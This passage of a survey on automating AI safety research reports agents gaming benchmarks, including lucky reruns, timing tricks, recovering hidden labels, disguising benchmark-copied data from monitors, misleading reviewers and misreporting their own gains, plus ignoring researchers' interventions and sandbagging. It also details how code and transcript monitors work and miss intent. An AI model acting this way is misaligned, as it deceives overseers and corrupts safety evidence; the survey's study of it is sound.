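One reason is that the papers left out important decisions. Both systems sometimes tested on part of the data, or on data they had generated themselves, without reporting it. When choosing which experiments to report, both also favoured those with strong test scores, even if the training or validation results were weak. Newer agents may keep better records, but an auditor that is wrong a quarter of the time can't replace a person who reads the code.

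The person checking the assistant's work doesn't have to read every line with equal care. For example, with the sycophancy method that trains a model to prefer its own firm reply to its own concession, the main things to check are whether the same model wrote both replies, whether the comparison copy stays frozen, and how many training runs the reported score is based on.

An agent may also be wrong about why its method works. Fulcrum, which is developing a benchmark for AI research, describes an example in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026). Claude Fable 5 had to reduce the time needed to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy, a problem from general AI research rather than safety. In its final report on one run, it took credit for several components that were already in the program it started with. It also claimed to have improved on a starting time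 of 12 seconds, although the first scored time was about 2.2 seconds. To test whether each component helps, a researcher can remove one at a time and train again.

### The best of several noisy scores

Training twice with the same method produces slightly different models, and an AI judge may give the same answer two different grades. An agent that submits one method repeatedly and keeps the highest score will therefore seem to make progress.

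Suppose the method's true score is 60, and individual scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. If they follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

expected best of ten = 60 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 63

The agent has gained 3 points without improving anything. On average, the best of two submissions would score 1.1 points too high, and the best of twenty would score 3.7 points too high.

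*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to companies that privately test several variants of a model for a public ranking. For N identical variants, it uses the approximation

expected gain = σ √(2 ln N)

where σ is the standard deviation of one score. With 50 variants and a σ of 6.34 points on that ranking's scale, the gain is 17.7 points. The formula gives too high a value when N is small. For the ten submissions above, it gives 4.3 points instead of 3.1, so it is more useful as an upper limit.

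The remedy is to discard the winning score and run the method again. Five new runs would average about 60, with a standard error of 2/√5, or 0.9 points. Including the old score in the average would keep some of the luck in the estimate. In the full list of submissions, the spread among near-identical entries shows how noisy the score is.

Luck also affects comparisons of different methods, even if the agent submits each one only once. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect in public rankings of language models, where some models score higher because the benchmark's particular tasks happen to suit them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders among 173 entries scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate is 0.9 percentage points too high. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller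 than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated excess for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

To get these estimates, they repeatedly drew m tasks at random from the full set of N, allowing repeats, and found the winner on each draw:

excess = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the drawn tasks − its score on all tasks)

The square root adjusts for the smaller samples being noisier than the full benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified, m was 268, so an average difference of about 1.2 points within the draws corresponds to an excess of 0.9.

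A safety team can more simply choose the winner on one half of the tasks and report the winner's score on the other half, as Xu and colleagues did to test their correction. With an agent, this works only if the agent never receives scores on the second half. The correction assumes a fixed set of competitors, but an agent designs each new submission in response to earlier scores, so the true excess is probably larger than it estimates.

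### A gain that shrank from 22% to 7.6%

In Fulcrum's image-classification project, a careful check reduced the measured improvement in running time from 22.0% to 7.6%. Fable 5 began with the fastest known program, which took 1.98 seconds. The 22.0% figure came from a scoring system that timed each version only 4 to 16 times. Fulcrum then audited the code, removed the changes that affected only the measurement, and ran the best remaining program 200 times, measuring a time of 1.83 seconds.

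The tricks included moving work outside the timed part of the program and looking for faster machines. The improvement that remained without them was still a new record. It came from starting training on smaller images, a sensible idea that people had used on other image datasets but not in the published record attempts on this one. A checker who rejected the whole run because of the tricks would have thrown away a good result.

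Fable 5 often turned to these tricks after finishing what it treated as the real work. In the best run, it declared the work complete with half of its budget left. The harness then prompted it to keep improving the score, and it began looking for ways to influence the timing. Letting an agent stop when it runs out of good ideas would probably help.

### How agents gamed their scores in the safety studies

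New seeds don't help if the fault is in the test itself, because a method that exploits the test will score well every time. Wen and colleagues, whose agents trained a strong model on a weak model's labels, found several kinds of gaming:

- The agents found patterns in the mathematics and programming data that gave away many of the labels.
- They selected models with lucky seeds, in an extreme case using each winner to train the next generation.
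- They misused the scoring service to recover some of the hidden labels.
- They ran the programs whose correctness the strong model was supposed to judge.

Running the program bypassed the research question of how to learn from a weak teacher, though it is normally a sensible way to find out whether a program works. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues recommend using entirely new datasets to expose the patterns, since retraining with new seeds would expose only a model that did well by luck.

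Chen and colleagues, whose agents worked on ten alignment failures, flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating and excluded them. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In 10 cases, an agent built training data that copied a benchmark's format while trying to get it past the monitor, and in 8, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases belong to more than one group.

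None of the 39 became a method the study reported. Only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. This is reassuring about the study's main results. The 2.4% is a minimum, though, because it includes only cheating that a monitor recognised.

### What the safeguards catch and miss

Chen and colleagues built several checks into their harness. Each method needs a short paper that cites at least five earlier works and gives the loss, the data and the training settings. The paper is frozen before training so that the rationale can't change to fit the result. It lets people understand a method without rerunning it, but it doesn't protect against luck. An agent can write an honest paper and still submit the same model ten times, and a reader of the winning paper doesn't see how many others lost.

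Two monitors then read the code. One enforces the rules on training data, which also forbid any use of benchmark data. The other compares the code with the paper and rejects the method if they differ or if the paper leaves out a detail needed to repeat the work. Approval applies only to that exact code, so an agent can't get a harmless program approved and then replace it.

These monitors are less reliable when a violation depends on intent. One agent planned to present its training constraints as "genuinely generic" so that they wouldn't look like copies of a benchmark's categories. Someone who reads only the code may believe that description. The monitor that enforces the data rules also runs on the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8, so it may miss the same problems they do.

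Isolating the test data prevents an agent from reading the questions or answers, since the operating system blocks access to the files. The agent can still use what the model already knows about a public benchmark. The agent that worried about copying a benchmark's categories evidently knew them without seeing the test file. Repeated scores can also gradually reveal the test.

After each run, another monitor reads the complete record, including the agent's reasoning. It divides the record into chunks, and a judge model rates each chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a cheat the agent carried out). A single chunk rated 4 or 5 flags the method, even if the attempt to cheat failed or another check blocked it. Claude Opus 4.8 then reads the full flagged record to confirm the finding. This monitor can catch deliberate reruns, which look innocent in the code, because agents often explain in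 their reasoning why they are resubmitting.

Monitoring can miss an agent that doesn't write down its intentions. Chen and colleagues don't think their agents were trying hard to avoid detection. Even the best monitor that Li and colleagues tested on HackBench missed many hacks. Some 2026 models can also underperform on purpose without being detected. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this in adversarial tests. This makes any test of an assistant's ability less reliable.

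### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact examined three of its own automated projects in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). In each, a group of 4 to 6 Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results. The agents could read one another's submissions and saw their scores on a leaderboard.

The team's most useful tool was what it calls a check-in. Partway through a run, the software copies an agent's conversation and asks the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without competition. A judge model then rates from 0 to 100 how well the agent's stated goal and behaviour match what the researcher wanted. Because only the copy receives the questions, they don't influence the run. The answers are still weak evidence, since an agent can lie and the second question hints at the problem.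 A low rating is mainly a reason to read that agent's submissions.

In the first project, the agents had to teach a model artificial concepts, each a bundle of features such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in missing features. The score rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that the run had gone well. The overall result was good, but the check-ins showed behavior the researcher had missed. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another ignored the public test and worked directly on raising its score on the supposedly held-out test. A third decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row.

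The "held-out" test was part of the problem. Its questions were hidden, but the agents saw their score on it after every submission, so it became another target to optimize. A test can show whether a gain carries over only if the agents don't see its results until they have finished.

In another project, which went badly from the start, agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread through the AI safety community. AI judges scored the drafts, and one agent noticed that one part of the scoring had given the same text both 5.75 and 3.0. Soon all the agents were resubmitting unchanged drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed.

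The researchers intervened three times. They asked the agents to try something new, changed the weights in the score, and supplied a better draft to build on. Each time, the agents went back to resubmitting. They put their original instructions to maximise the score ahead of the later requests. Arcadia Impact acknowledges that the assignment may have made matters worse, because it fixed the conclusion in advance and asked for evidence on only one side.

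A second run of the blog project, with a different model and no interventions, produced the same behaviour. The run had some value, although the researcher dismissed it as worthless. After a restart, one agent stopped resubmitting and began to collect posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, but it went back to chasing the score when it lost first place on the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues found less of this, possibly in part because their harness starts every attempt in a fresh session, though their tasks and scoring were also very different.

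In the most successful of the three projects, the agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) that would survive later fine-tuning. Their first methods scored so high that there was almost no room for improvement on the original scale. The agents then designed harder tests, improved their methods against those, and found a way to make the backdoor last. A second run with one fewer agent went much the same way.

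Arcadia Impact's explanation is that the agents turned to what the researchers wanted because they could no longer chase the score. That is plausible, but the three projects differed in much more than their scoring. The backdoor task was concrete, and the agents still worked towards numerical targets, though they had chosen these themselves. Chen and colleagues also got useful methods from agents that were raising a score. Once a score nears its maximum, it would be sensible to have agents propose harder tests and have a person check those tests before relying on them.

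Because the repeated runs were so similar, a short trial may also reveal how agents are likely to game a task before a team pays for a full run.

Even the successful project was hard to check, because the agents' reports became less readable as the run went on. According to one title, the result "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". Researchers who ask another AI system to summarise such reports may only confirm their first impression, since they tend to ask about what they expect to find. A possible remedy is to have a second agent that hasn't seen the run rebuild the method from the written description alone, then score the rebuilt version. If the second agent fails, the description probably leaves out something that a human reader would need too.

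## Combining many results into a judgement of safety

Even if every run passes these checks, a company still has to decide whether its new model is safe enough to use. No single experiment can settle that, so someone has to weigh audits, training results and studies of the model's internal activity together. Bowkis and colleagues call the result an overall safety assessment, and theirs estimates how likely the next model is to be scheming. The estimate should be calibrated, which means that if a company puts the risk at 1% for each of a hundred models, about one of them is scheming.

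Companies already publish documents of this kind. Anthropic put the overall risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible", citing internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, also covers experience with earlier models, the monitoring of training and the model's ability to keep secrets. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the August edition of Anthropic's risk report is 186 pages long, and the company publishes a new one every three to six months.

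### A wrong assessment without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan that several researchers have proposed in some form. Under this plan, people confirm that today's agents aren't scheming, then use them to study the next, more capable model. If the assessment is good enough, the company releases that model, which then helps to assess its successor. People hand over more of the research at each step.

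An agent that sabotaged the research would ruin this plan. The agents might also fail to find a way to align the next model, but then people would at least know it. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and ask what could go wrong if no agent is plotting anything. Their argument has four steps:

1. Researchers can measure alignment only through proxies, such as honesty tests.
2. People make systematic mistakes when they judge what a proxy result implies about the real model. Agents that learn from people's ratings will make such mistakes too, and reviewers will miss some of them.
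3. Even studies without mistakes can mislead when someone combines them, because they may share an assumption. If ten papers all rely on the same theory of how models adopt personas, and the theory is wrong, all ten lose their value together.
4. An assessment that treats the ten papers as separate evidence will be far too confident, and the company may release a dangerous model.

The links between studies can also change suddenly. For example, many studies might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If the next model can, all of those studies fail at once.

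### Five passing studies

Suppose five studies test a new model. Each would pass a safe model 80% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time. Before seeing any results, the company considers the model as likely to be safe as unsafe. All five studies pass it. If they are independent, Bayes' rule gives

P(safe) = 0.8⁵ / (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) ≈ 99.9%

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes all five pass whatever the truth. For example, they might all use an AI judge that overlooks the same kind of deception. The probability of five passes is then

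safe model: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.395

unsafe model: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.100

P(safe) = 0.395 / (0.395 + 0.100) ≈ 80%

A single study without the flaw would also have given 80% confidence that the model is safe, so the other four added almost nothing. The chance that the model is unsafe rose from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. Even a 1% chance of a shared flaw lowers confidence to 97%.

If the model passes a sixth study that could have the same flaw, confidence falls slightly, to 77%. A safe model would pass six sound tests in a row only 26% of the time, so the perfect record makes the flaw more likely. If the sixth study uses a different method that can't have the flaw, a pass raises confidence to 94%. A team that can run only one more study should therefore look for a new method instead of repeating an old one.

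The 10% is hard to choose in practice, since nobody can look up the chance of a flaw that nobody has noticed. The result also depends heavily on the starting odds. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a post that current assessments aren't critical, because models like Mythos Preview seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If the company in the example had started 99% sure that its model was safe, it would finish 99.7% sure, even with the possible flaw. But nearly all of that confidence comes from the starting assumption, which will be harder to defend for more capable models.

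### Whether AI errors are harder to spot

People also write studies with shared flaws, and reviewers miss human errors. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-made research may be harder to spot:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that people don't notice.
- Agents make mistakes that people rarely make, such as giving a secret test a revealing file name, and reviewers don't think to look for them.
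- Agents often share parameters, training data and training methods, so their studies are more likely to go wrong in the same way.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have little time for each study, and the links between studies become harder to trace.
- Methods for aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and the last is a prediction about research that doesn't exist yet. For the first, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. These results show that agents misreport their work when a task is too hard, but not that people fail to notice, since the testers did.

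The best evidence is for correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of independent votes for k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

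At this correlation, no number of judges could provide the equivalent of more than about 2.6 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. Some sentences were ambiguous, so an answer marked wrong may have been a reasonable opinion, but the result was much the same on a test with definite answers.

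*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an even stronger effect for rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones.

One might hope to avoid the problem by having a model from one company check a model from another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. The chance that two models both accept a false claim is

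p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two independent models would both accept 0.5% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 2.5%.

In one set of comparisons, where the models' verdicts were read from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the activity was read in another way. A more accurate checker therefore often helps more than one from a different company. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

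They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. The check can't detect a shared error when both models accept only the false statement. A safety team could try something similar by asking one AI reviewer whether a set of results supports releasing a model, and a fresh copy whether the same results support holding it back.

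None of these experiments involved safety research, and most of the models are now old, but the results show that agreement between AI systems can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

### How human research compares

People's judgements are correlated too, but apparently less so. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence tasks, about twice as many as the nine models. The estimate is rough because it treats the people as interchangeable.

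Alignment research done by humans has few independent checks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers in a pilot and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%.

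Safety assessments made by people also have some of the faults that Bowkis and colleagues fear. Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was very good at hiding its actions and understood its own situation, and that tests showed Gemini lacked both abilities. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) had six people review the case for about a day a week over three months.

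The reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. The tests were also less independent than their number suggested. The theory behind them didn't account for severe harm that happens without stealth, such as in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers chose not to publish numerical weights for the evidence, partly because the results overlapped and the weights would have been too subjective.

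This supports the argument of Bowkis and colleagues in that experts do struggle to judge proxies and combine overlapping evidence, but weakens it in that the problem existed before agents did the research. That agents make it worse is still mostly a prediction. Researchers could test this by planting errors in human-written and AI-written studies and counting how many the reviewers catch. The post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* outlines a similar experiment, in which safety researchers would unknowingly receive faulty AI outputs. Its author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might.

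### Why it is risky to learn from mistakes

Other sciences have recovered from serious errors. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments and then the theory of relativity led them to give up the idea, and the delay did little harm. In alignment, however, a company may discover that its safety assessment was wrong only after it has released a dangerous model.

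*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to a patient shows whether it works but may kill the patient, while testing it in a dish is safe but may give misleading results. Capability researchers get fairly direct and safe feedback from benchmark scores. The direct test of whether a superintelligence is aligned is to release it and see what happens, which is unsafe.

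Current assessments rely partly on feedback from real use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low, although it considered several supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company doesn't have this evidence when it first decides whether to release a model. The evidence also does little to rule out a model that would behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage.

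Tests before release can miss problems that appear soon afterwards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. The institute recommends releasing models in stages, monitoring them and renewing permission regularly.

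The Mythos Preview case shows that people can sometimes correct an assessment in time, so Bowkis and colleagues may be too pessimistic about models whose failures are visible and limited. Their argument is much stronger for a model that could hide its aims and whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

### Two possible remedies

Developers can't solve the problem just by collecting more human ratings, because people would approve the same errors again. Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to train agents for this work and think neither is ready.

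One approach is generalisation, which means training an agent on an easier task and relying on the skill to carry over to a harder one. Suppose developers want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They have no correct answers to score its designs against, but they can train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests and score those predictions. The agent may learn what makes models lie, or only the quirks of those tests. To find out which, people would have to judge the experiments it designs, which they can't do reliably.

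Researchers could study how far an agent's skills carry over from easier questions to harder ones in a field where only experts can judge the hard questions. They could train the agent with non-experts' ratings on the easier questions, then ask experts whether it also does well on the hard ones. The results wouldn't show whether skills carry over in the same way to research that no expert can judge.

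The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help supervise AI. In debate, for example, two agents argue for opposite answers, and a person judges only the point their disagreement depends on. Other methods divide a difficult question into smaller ones. Some of these still need expert judgement, such as how far the results of an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a new large one. Dividing the question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

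Combining the answers is the bigger obstacle. If each step of a logical proof is correct, so is the conclusion, but a safety assessment combines probabilities. In the example of the five studies, a person could judge every study correctly and still not know whether to be 99.9% or 80% confident. Existing methods of scalable oversight have no good way to handle this. Safety engineers sometimes draw a network that shows which results depend on which assumptions and calculate the combined probability from it, but this helps only with the connections they have thought of.

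Bowkis and colleagues also suggest replacing a large collection of studies with a few new ones that capture what was learned from it. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. The accuracy of its predictions would show how well the new studies summarize the collection. People could then check the few new studies carefully. But if the original studies share a flaw, an accurate summary will preserve it, so people would still need evidence from outside the collection.

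### Replies and later work

Chen and colleagues reply that their kind of work is comparatively safe to automate, because they use a benchmark to test whether a fix works instead of relying on fallible human judgement. That answers much of the worry about errors in a single experiment. But a company still wouldn't know how much it could conclude about a new model from ten such experiments, particularly as all ten used Petri for their audits and could have missed the same problems. Carlsmith is more hopeful that work people can check will help them evaluate the rest.

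Another reply is that people will trust AI-written research less. If they know that it contains errors but not where, they may give millions of AI papers only as much weight as thousands of human ones, and the main harm would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This is plausible for careful readers, but a company in a hurry to release a model has a reason to believe favourable results. How much less people should trust the research also depends on how strongly its errors are correlated, which nobody knows.

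Outside reviewers can apply some of that distrust. Two months after its review of the sabotage report, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR had access to unpublished material for this review, whereas the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had only limited contact with the company and spent part of their time working out what the case was meant to cover.

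Later work also covers whether decision makers understand the evidence. Writing a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but an AI system can now write a convincing one for them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision makers show they can explain the case, reason from it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. The decision makers would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

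Barrett and Bloomfield's team tried this on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The team looked for simplifications in the safety argument and asked whether each was accurate enough for the decision. This led them to change the design as well as the argument. They wrote tests of the decision maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet.

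## Whether to build models specialised for safety research

People disagree about whether it is enough to give general models good instructions and tools, or whether developers should also make models better at safety research in particular. They also disagree about whether to do this by training a narrow model, and whether the assistant should act alone or work alongside a researcher. Demski, for example, wants models that are better at safety work but thinks the industry is too keen on autonomy.

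Much of the debate relies on an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

### Good at code, poor at safety theory

When Demski wrote *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024), models such as Claude 2 and GPT-4 often produced faulty code, but Demski could keep pointing out the faults until the program worked. The same models were useless for Demski's safety research, which uses mathematics to make philosophical ideas precise. They agreed with everything, summarised Demski's points, and were usually wrong when they tried to reason step by step. This was puzzling because writing a program and writing a set of axioms both turn an informal description into a formal one.

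Demski thought that scarce training data and the difficulty of the subject explained only part of the gap. The gap may also arise because models help beginners more than experts, and Demski is a better safety researcher than programmer. A commenter pointed out that many safety researchers spend much of their time on ordinary machine learning and mathematics. The essay is one expert's impression of models that are now long out of date, but Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap between engineering and scientific judgement in 2026.

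If models speed up programming more than safety theory, they probably speed up the development of powerful AI more than the work of making it safe. Demski therefore proposed that companies make it a safety priority for their models, including those they sell to the public, to be more useful for safety research than for capability research. Companies may not do this unprompted, because a program can grade code or a mathematical answer millions of times during training, but no comparable grader exists for arguments about what an AI system should value.

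### Measuring conceptual reasoning

In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), from Redwood Research and Anthropic, tried to make this skill measurable. They argue that once AI can reduce AI risk as well as human experts can, it may produce far more of this work than people do, so it matters a great deal whether AI reaches that point before or after it gains dangerous abilities. In a forum version of the announcement, Cooper explains that ordinary feedback is hard to get because nobody has experience with AI systems more capable than any human, and because people may have to get some decisions right the first time.

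The index combines three benchmarks. The largest, LMCA, has 560 short texts that each defend a position, and 1,461 arguments against them. A model rates the quality of each argument, and Epoch AI reports its score as the correlation between its ratings and those of human experts. Experts can often agree that an argument is bad even when they disagree about the position it attacks, so the test doesn't require anyone to settle the philosophical question.

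The second benchmark, ACCoRD, checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. One copy of the model might estimate the probability of A, and another the probability of both A and B. The answers should satisfy

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations where something can predict the model's behaviour or where the model interacts with near-copies of itself. The overall score is a weighted average:

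index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

A score of zero corresponds to random guessing. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an excellent judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the human ratings are noisy. The practical maximum for the index is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6.

Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other tests, but not on this index. This suggests that conceptual skill is at least partly separate from general ability. But scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the team loosely expects LMCA to approach its ceiling in about a year, so companies may be improving the skill without specifically trying to.

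The index also has weaknesses as a training target. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments, so a model that learned to match the ratings might partly learn one person's taste. This is less of a worry because raters agreed with each other more than people agreed with models. The index also measures only how well a model judges arguments, whereas a researcher may want an assistant that can come up with them. LMCA can test this too, by having one model write a new argument and another rate it, but those results don't yet count towards the index.

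Scores like these could help researchers decide what to delegate. A team might let a model with a high LMCA score sort through objections to a safety plan but not write the plan. frmsaul proposes a broader benchmark for the same purpose, limited to tasks that a program can score.

### The case against: capability externalities

Safety work has a capability externality when it unintentionally makes AI more powerful in general. The standard example, which frmsaul also mentions, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers developed it partly to align models, but it also made them much more useful as products.

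Opponents of specialisation fear that it would also speed up general AI research. Today's models are weak at messy conceptual questions and unreliable at tasks without a right answer. These faults hold back both safety research and general AI research, which can require choosing a promising direction or inventing a new kind of network. A project that fixed them for safety research might therefore give companies the capabilities they lacked.

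Companies could also copy the method. Asking a model to "think step by step" improved answers to many kinds of problem and helped to inspire the reasoning models that companies now sell, though it once looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers. Training on logic puzzles has also improved scores on unrelated mathematics tests. A safety team might try to keep a powerful technique secret, but others may be able to reproduce it from even a vague description.

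Faster AI progress particularly harms safety work that takes calendar time. Advocates of a pause have to persuade politicians, engineers have to develop ways to verify agreements about computing power, and new organisations have to raise money. Better assistants would help only a little with any of this. Some theoretical ideas may also need years of thought from one person, which extra assistants can't easily replace.

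Supporters of specialisation often believe that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve because companies neglect it. When asked about the risk, some answer that companies have already found all the easy ways to make AI more powerful. Both claims can't be true if conceptual reasoning contributes much to general ability, because improving it would then be an easy gain that companies had missed.

Someone can accept this argument without believing that specialisation would do more harm than good. They only need to think that other safety work, such as finding out how to stop models from recognising tests, is equally promising and less risky.

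### How far a trained skill spreads

Supporters reply that the overlap is small. One of the few living speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without being able to make it much better at debating ethics in general. Similarly, some skills may matter for philosophy but hardly at all for AI research.

As a small example, when supporters were developing decision theory questions, two older Claude models sometimes reasoned that an action was better "because 0>1". They didn't seem to make such mistakes in ordinary mathematics. A few training examples might have fixed the problem, but they would hardly have improved the models' general mathematical ability.

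The type of intervention also matters, because a new training technique may work in many fields, while a dataset is harder to reuse. Supporters suggest recording philosophers' discussions, collecting good test questions, and doing the tedious work of writing instructions for AI graders. Companies have less use for better AI graders in mathematics and programming, where automatic tests already work well. Capability researchers consulted by one supporter said that training on one type of task usually does little to improve performance on others, though step-by-step reasoning and training to follow instructions are exceptions.

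There is some evidence for this from ordinary programming. Li and colleagues' larger model got worse at repairing software with a simulated user after training on coding problems without simulated conversations, so even closely related skills don't always improve together. But this is one result in a different field, and it doesn't show what training on philosophical arguments would do.

A direct and fairly simple test would be to train a model on conceptual arguments, then measure the change in its scores on both the Conceptual Reasoning Index and a test of AI research. If only the first score improved, the main objection would be much weaker. A second test should check whether the training technique also works on data from AI research, since the objection concerns copying the technique as well as the model itself.

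Where the skills do overlap, supporters argue that companies already spend so much on them that a small safety team would make little difference. This argument is convincing for coding and mathematics, but less so for abilities that companies want but don't yet know how to train.

Supporters worry more about abilities that would help an AI system take over but that companies have little reason to develop. One is finding flaws in the safeguards meant to contain a model. Few others are training this ability, so a safety team could advance it considerably. Safety researchers also need it to test those safeguards, so a team training an assistant should assess each task individually instead of treating all safety research as equally safe to automate.

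### When an earlier assistant is worth less time

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Demski went further than in 2024 and suggested that safety researchers themselves work on certain capabilities: applying knowledge of human values even when programming, using each piece of knowledge wherever it is relevant, following reasons instead of inventing excuses, and recognising gaps in knowledge. A commenter objected that such work achieves nothing if it brings both useful and dangerous AI forward by a day, since safety researchers could get the same better assistants by waiting six months.

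A simple calculation shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose good assistants would otherwise arrive in 12 months and dangerous AI in 36. Researchers complete one unit of safety work a month without the assistants and b units with them. If a project brings the assistants forward by u months and dangerous AI forward by d months, then

change in total safety work = b(u − d) − u

With u = 3 and d = 1, researchers lose three months of unaided work and gain two months of aided work. The total rises if the assistants make them more than 1.5 times as productive, or more than 3 times if d = 2. If u and d are equal, as in the commenter's example, the project always reduces the total. For work that assistants don't speed up at all, such as building political support, b is 1 and the change is −d, so any acceleration of dangerous AI is a loss.

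Nobody knows u or d, and much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about them. The formula also treats all safety work as equally good. Demski cares a lot about quality, and thinks an early AI system that admits it doesn't know how to align its successor would be much better than one that gives a convincing wrong answer. Such an admission helps only if companies listen. Demski concedes that if companies would go ahead whatever their own AI advised, sharing almost any insight that makes AI more capable would be a bad idea.

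### Whether skill or trust is the limit

A model has to be trustworthy as well as skilled before people can hand research over to it. Opponents of specialised models think trustworthiness will be harder to achieve than skill. Models will probably become good at research as they become more capable, but they still flatter and mislead users and depart from the character their developers intended. If opponents are right, time spent on alignment would help automated research at least as much as time spent on skill, usually with fewer side effects.

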